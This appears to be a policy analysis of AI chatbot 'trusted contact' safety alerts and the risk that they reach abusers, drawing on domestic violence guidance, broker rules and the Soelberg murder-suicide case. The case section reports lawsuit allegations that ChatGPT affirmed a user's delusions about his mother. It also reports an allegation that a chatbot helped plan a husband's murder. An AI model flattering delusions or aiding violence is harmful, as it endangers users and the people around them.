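The National Network to End Domestic Violence (NNEDV), which represents 56 coalitions of domestic violence organisations across the United States and its territories, wrote *Artificial Intelligence & Victim Services* for advocates who support survivors. Most of the guide covers advocates' own use of AI tools. It advises them never to use a general chatbot in place of a human advocate, and to assume that a company may save or share whatever they type. It also calls automated assessment of a survivor's risk "both dangerous and unethical", because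 every survivor's situation is different and such systems have a record of bias and error.

OpenAI's alerts go through a human reviewer, which partly answers this objection. But the reviewer sees only the conversation and can't ask the user who is at home or what happened last time, as an advocate could. The software also selects which conversations the reviewer sees.

NNEDV's guide explains that American laws on victim services generally prohibit sharing a survivor's identifying information without consent that is informed, specific and limited in time. Those laws don't bind OpenAI, but under their standard, a user who ticked a box two years ago, possibly with her partner watching, would not have given valid consent to an alert today.

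Deleting a chat may not remove the danger. NNEDV's *New OpenAI Court Order Raises Serious Concerns About AI Privacy and Safety* (2025) warned about a court order that made OpenAI keep even chats users had deleted. NNEDV's president, Stephanie Love-Patterson, feared "exposure, misuse, or weaponization in court". The court lifted the general requirement later that year, but another lawsuit could lead to a similar order. Any safeguard that makes a company keep more records of abuse adds to this risk.

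NNEDV's technology safety website also recommends that people whose phones may be monitored agree on a code word with friends or family, who are told in advance what it means and what to do. This is much simpler than an alert, and a partner who reads the code word learns nothing from it. But the person in danger has to send it, and a suicidal person may not.

### The Soelberg case

A contact can also be the wrong person to alert even if they have done nothing wrong. The user in the printer incident described earlier, Stein-Erik Soelberg, lived with his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, in Greenwich, Connecticut.

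Officers found Soelberg and his mother dead during a welfare check in August 2025. The medical examiner ruled her death a homicide and his a suicide (Greenwich Free Press, *CT Office of Chief Medical Examiner*). Police said Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker, had beaten and strangled his mother and then killed himself (Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025, *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over ‘paranoid delusions’*). He had moved in with her some years earlier, and police had arrested him more than once while he lived there, according to Greenwich Free Press' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Intensified Old Greenwich Man’s Delusions*.

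He posted hours of videos on YouTube showing some of his conversations with ChatGPT. In them, the chatbot told him that he wasn't mentally ill and agreed that people were conspiring against him. Collins and colleagues report that it also affirmed his beliefs that his mother was monitoring him and that she and a friend had tried to poison him through his car's vents. The public chats contain no specific discussion of him killing his mother or himself.

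The rest is disputed. Adams's estate alleges that OpenAI released a defective product that worsened her son's delusions and directed them at her, and that ChatGPT never suggested he see a mental health professional. The complaint also describes the printer incident, as Gülen reported in *Lawsuit claims ChatGPT drove man to murder his mother and kill himself* (2025). OpenAI called the situation heartbreaking and did not respond to the specific claims. The estate says the company has refused to hand over the full chat history, so the unpublished conversations could support or weaken these allegations.

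Soelberg's own estate is also suing. It goes further, claiming that ChatGPT encouraged him to kill his mother and that neither death would have happened without it, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*. In April 2026 a federal judge let this case continue alongside the Adams estate's case in state court. The decision was procedural, and no court has yet ruled on whether ChatGPT contributed to either death.

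### Whether an alert would have protected his mother

Trusted Contact didn't exist in 2025. If it had, the public chats probably wouldn't have triggered an alert, because they contain no mention of suicide. Soelberg would also have had to name his mother as his contact, which is hard to imagine once he thought she was poisoning him. But he might have named her a few years earlier and never changed the setting.

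If he had named his mother as his trusted contact and then told ChatGPT that he wanted to die, ChatGPT would first have warned him that OpenAI might notify her. He already believed that she was spying on him through a printer, so he could easily have taken the warning as proof that the chatbot was reporting to her too. She would then have received a message asking her to check on him, with no hint that he was afraid of her. At 83, she might have gone to his room alone to ask about it.

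She could also have called a doctor, and perhaps he would have got treatment in time. But an ordinary alert seems more likely to have endangered her than protected her.

A warning about the danger to Adams herself might have helped more. The complaint stresses that she "had no knowledge" that the product was telling her son she was a threat. If OpenAI had told her that he saw her as an enemy, and advised her to stay somewhere else and get professional advice, she would have had a chance to protect herself. Such a message would have been closer to the warnings therapists give potential victims than to a safety alert, and it would have had to reach her without his knowledge.

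OpenAI would still have needed a reason to send a warning. Most people with delusions about a relative never attack that relative, so warning every relative would frighten many families and could drive patients out of their homes. The public chats probably wouldn't have met even OpenAI's standard for calling the police. It would have been better to alert a sister or a psychiatrist who had no part in the delusion than his mother, because they could have learned more about his state and arranged help without confronting him.

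### Telling abuse from delusion

A reviewer who reads that a user's mother or husband is watching them may not be able to tell whether it is true, because some real abuse sounds delusional. A woman who writes that her husband hears what she says in the car, changes the heating from his office and always knows where she has been could be describing a listening device, a smart thermostat and a tracker. If she is, and the reviewer decides she is psychotic and alerts her husband, the system has alerted her abuser and may have put her in more danger.

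An assistant could also mistake a safe contact for a dangerous one. According to Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*, a lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT fueled a North Carolina woman's delusions that her husband was abusive, then produced a plan to help her murder him. If those allegations are true, a system that accepted her account would have treated an innocent husband as an abuser.

The reviewer doesn't have to decide whether the husband is abusive before choosing whom to alert. If he is, he shouldn't get the alert. If he isn't, but she firmly believes he is, a worried call from him will probably make things worse. Either way, the alert should go to someone else. What happens next should differ, because she needs an advocate in the first case and a psychiatrist in the second, when her husband may also need a warning.

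### Checking that the user really agreed

A company could start by asking users whether they chose the contact themselves. But an app can't ask a user's partner to leave the room before it asks the question, as a doctor or social worker can. The partner may be sitting beside her or may read her answer later, and if he has installed spyware, he can see everything on the screen.

It would be better to ask a few days after setup, during an ordinary session, in words that don't mention abuse, such as "Do you still want Daniel to hear from us if we're worried?" If she says no, the settings page could keep showing Daniel as her contact while the company sends him nothing. This would deceive him, which seems justified if she is afraid of him.

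But the company wouldn't know that her answer was true. A man who plans to kill himself and doesn't want his sister to interfere could give the same answer, and his sister would still expect an alert. Some users would also find the question odd or alarming and give up on the feature.

### Removing a contact without a notice

ChatGPT notifies a trusted contact when the user removes them. A controlling partner would want to know why he was removed, so a victim may decide it is safer to keep him as her contact. OpenAI could stop sending the notice, but he might still check the settings on her phone and see that his name is gone. NNEDV's *Seeking Help Online* (2020) warns of a similar risk with browsing history, since deleting all of it may look suspicious to someone who checks it regularly.

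Silent removal would also take away a useful warning, like the notice Colin gets when Ruth deletes her plan. A friend who isn't told may keep relying on an arrangement that ended months ago.

If every arrangement ended after a year unless the user renewed it, "your role as trusted contact has ended" would be a routine message, and a partner would have less reason to suspect that the user had removed him. This would work better than letting users decide at the start whether removal will trigger a notice, which wouldn't help much because a partner who can make a user enrol can also choose that setting.

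### Asking again each year

Asking users to renew their contact each year would also remove many people they no longer trust before an alert went to them. People break up, fall out and forget about old settings, so an ex-husband could still be the contact years after a bitter divorce. Renewal would be less useful to a woman who still lives with the man who made her enrol, because he can make her renew as well.

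Requiring yearly renewal means that some people who want the feature will lose it through inattention. If 20% of them forget to renew each year, only about half will still have a contact after three years. Those who forget may well include people too depressed to deal with messages. The company could send several reminders, or keep the arrangement going when the user doesn't answer, but the second option would also keep an ex-husband as the contact if the user had forgotten he was listed.

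A reasonable compromise would be to let the arrangement continue for a few months after an unanswered reminder, then end it and tell both people. The contact would then know not to wait for an alert, and a good friend could suggest setting up the arrangement again.

### Having more than one contact

ChatGPT allows only one trusted contact, so a woman whose partner insists on being that contact can't also name her sister. If it allowed two, reviewers who had doubts about the partner could alert the sister.

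This works only if the company doesn't automatically alert every contact. If each contact has an independent 5% chance of being dangerous, alerting three instead of one would make a response more likely, but it would also raise the chance of alerting someone dangerous from 5% to 14%. The company could instead ask users to rank their contacts and try the next one if the first doesn't respond within, say, 15 minutes, though even that delay could matter in a suicidal crisis.

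Abusers often isolate their victims, so some users will have nobody to name except the abuser, or will have to name the abuser's mother as the second contact. A company could let a domestic violence service or a clinic serve as the contact instead, but few of these services could respond at 3am without more staff.

### Withholding an alert from a suspected abuser

The most direct safeguard is to withhold the alert when the conversation suggests that the contact is abusing the user. D'Rosario argues that the technology that now detects suicidal thoughts could also detect conversations about coercion and fear, and hide them from anyone else who uses the device. An assistant could use the same detection to withhold an alert.

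It would miss many cases. An undated whitepaper, *AI Safety Interfaces for Domestic Violence Support*, points out that people in abusive relationships often approach the subject indirectly, by asking whether a partner's behavior is normal or how to avoid making him angry. Peart and colleagues, whose test scenarios included domestic abuse, found that most chatbots responded poorly when worrying details came out gradually. A woman might describe her partner's behavior in March and her suicidal thoughts in October, without mentioning him the second time.

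To connect the two, the company would have to search months of her chats for signs of abuse and perhaps show them to a reviewer. It would then hold a record that it suspects her partner of abusing her, which he might find or his lawyer might demand. A user who agreed to monitoring for suicide risk hasn't necessarily agreed to this.

The company could ask her instead. ChatGPT already warns users before a reviewer reads the conversation, and the warning could include an option such as "Please don't contact this person." This requires no extra reading of her conversations and respects what she knows about her relationship. But a suicidal person could easily use the same option to keep a loving friend away.

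The table compares these approaches, using invented rates. It assumes 1,000 alerts about users who really are in danger, of which 50 would go to a dangerous contact.

| Approach | Alerts to a dangerous contact stopped | Alerts to a dangerous contact still sent | Alerts to a safe contact lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers read only the flagged conversation, recognize 30% of dangerous contacts and wrongly suspect 1% of safe ones | 15 | 35 | 10 |
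| Reviewers also read older chats, recognize 60% and wrongly suspect 3% | 30 | 20 | 29 |
| The user can refuse; 70% with a dangerous contact do, and so do 10% of the others | 35 | 15 | 95 |

Reading older chats blocks 15 more dangerous alerts, but it also blocks 19 more good ones and greatly reduces privacy. It would be worthwhile only if a dangerous alert did considerably more harm than a good one does good. Asking the user blocks the largest number of dangerous alerts, but at these rates it also blocks almost three good alerts for each dangerous one.

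If the alert went to a second safe contact in 80% of the cases where the user refused the first, the 95 lost alerts would fall to 19. Most of the abused users would also get help from someone. Some users would refuse every contact, but many of them would presumably have removed their contact anyway.

Asking the user and offering a second contact therefore seems the best combination. Reviewers should also withhold an alert if the flagged conversation gives them good reason to think the contact is dangerous, but they shouldn't search old chats for evidence.

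### The rule for brokers

American brokers have had a similar problem for longer. Since 2018, firms have had to make a reasonable effort to get the name of a trusted contact from each individual customer, who can refuse to give one. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees the firms, introduced the rules mainly to protect older people from financial exploitation. The exploiter is often a relative, who may also be the trusted contact.

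A firm can put a temporary hold on a payment if it reasonably believes that someone is exploiting a customer who is 65 or older, or who has an impairment that prevents them from protecting their own interests. It must then try to notify the trusted contact within two business days, unless it reasonably believes that the contact is involved in the exploitation. The firm doesn't need proof of this, so it can choose not to notify a nephew who seems to be emptying his aunt's account.

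OpenAI could adopt the same standard. It doesn't describe such an exception on its help pages, although its reviewers may already use their judgment. A written rule would help reviewers who now have to choose between alerting a man the user fears and missing a suicide.

Brokers, however, have two advantages over chatbot companies. A firm can often see suspicious behavior in its own records, such as a new signature or a sudden transfer to the nephew, while a chatbot company usually has only one person's account of a relationship. More importantly, the firm can still protect the customer without alerting the contact, by holding the money for 15 business days, or longer in some cases, while it investigates. If the firm is wrong about the nephew, the aunt may get her money late.

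If a chatbot company withholds the only alert and does nothing else, a suicidal user may get no help and, if the suspicion was right, may be alone with the abuser. The company should therefore prepare another response before it adopts this exception. It could offer to connect the user with a trained counselor who also understands domestic violence, by text because a phone call might be overheard. The counselor could ask whether it is safe to talk, which neither the software nor the reviewer can learn from a transcript.
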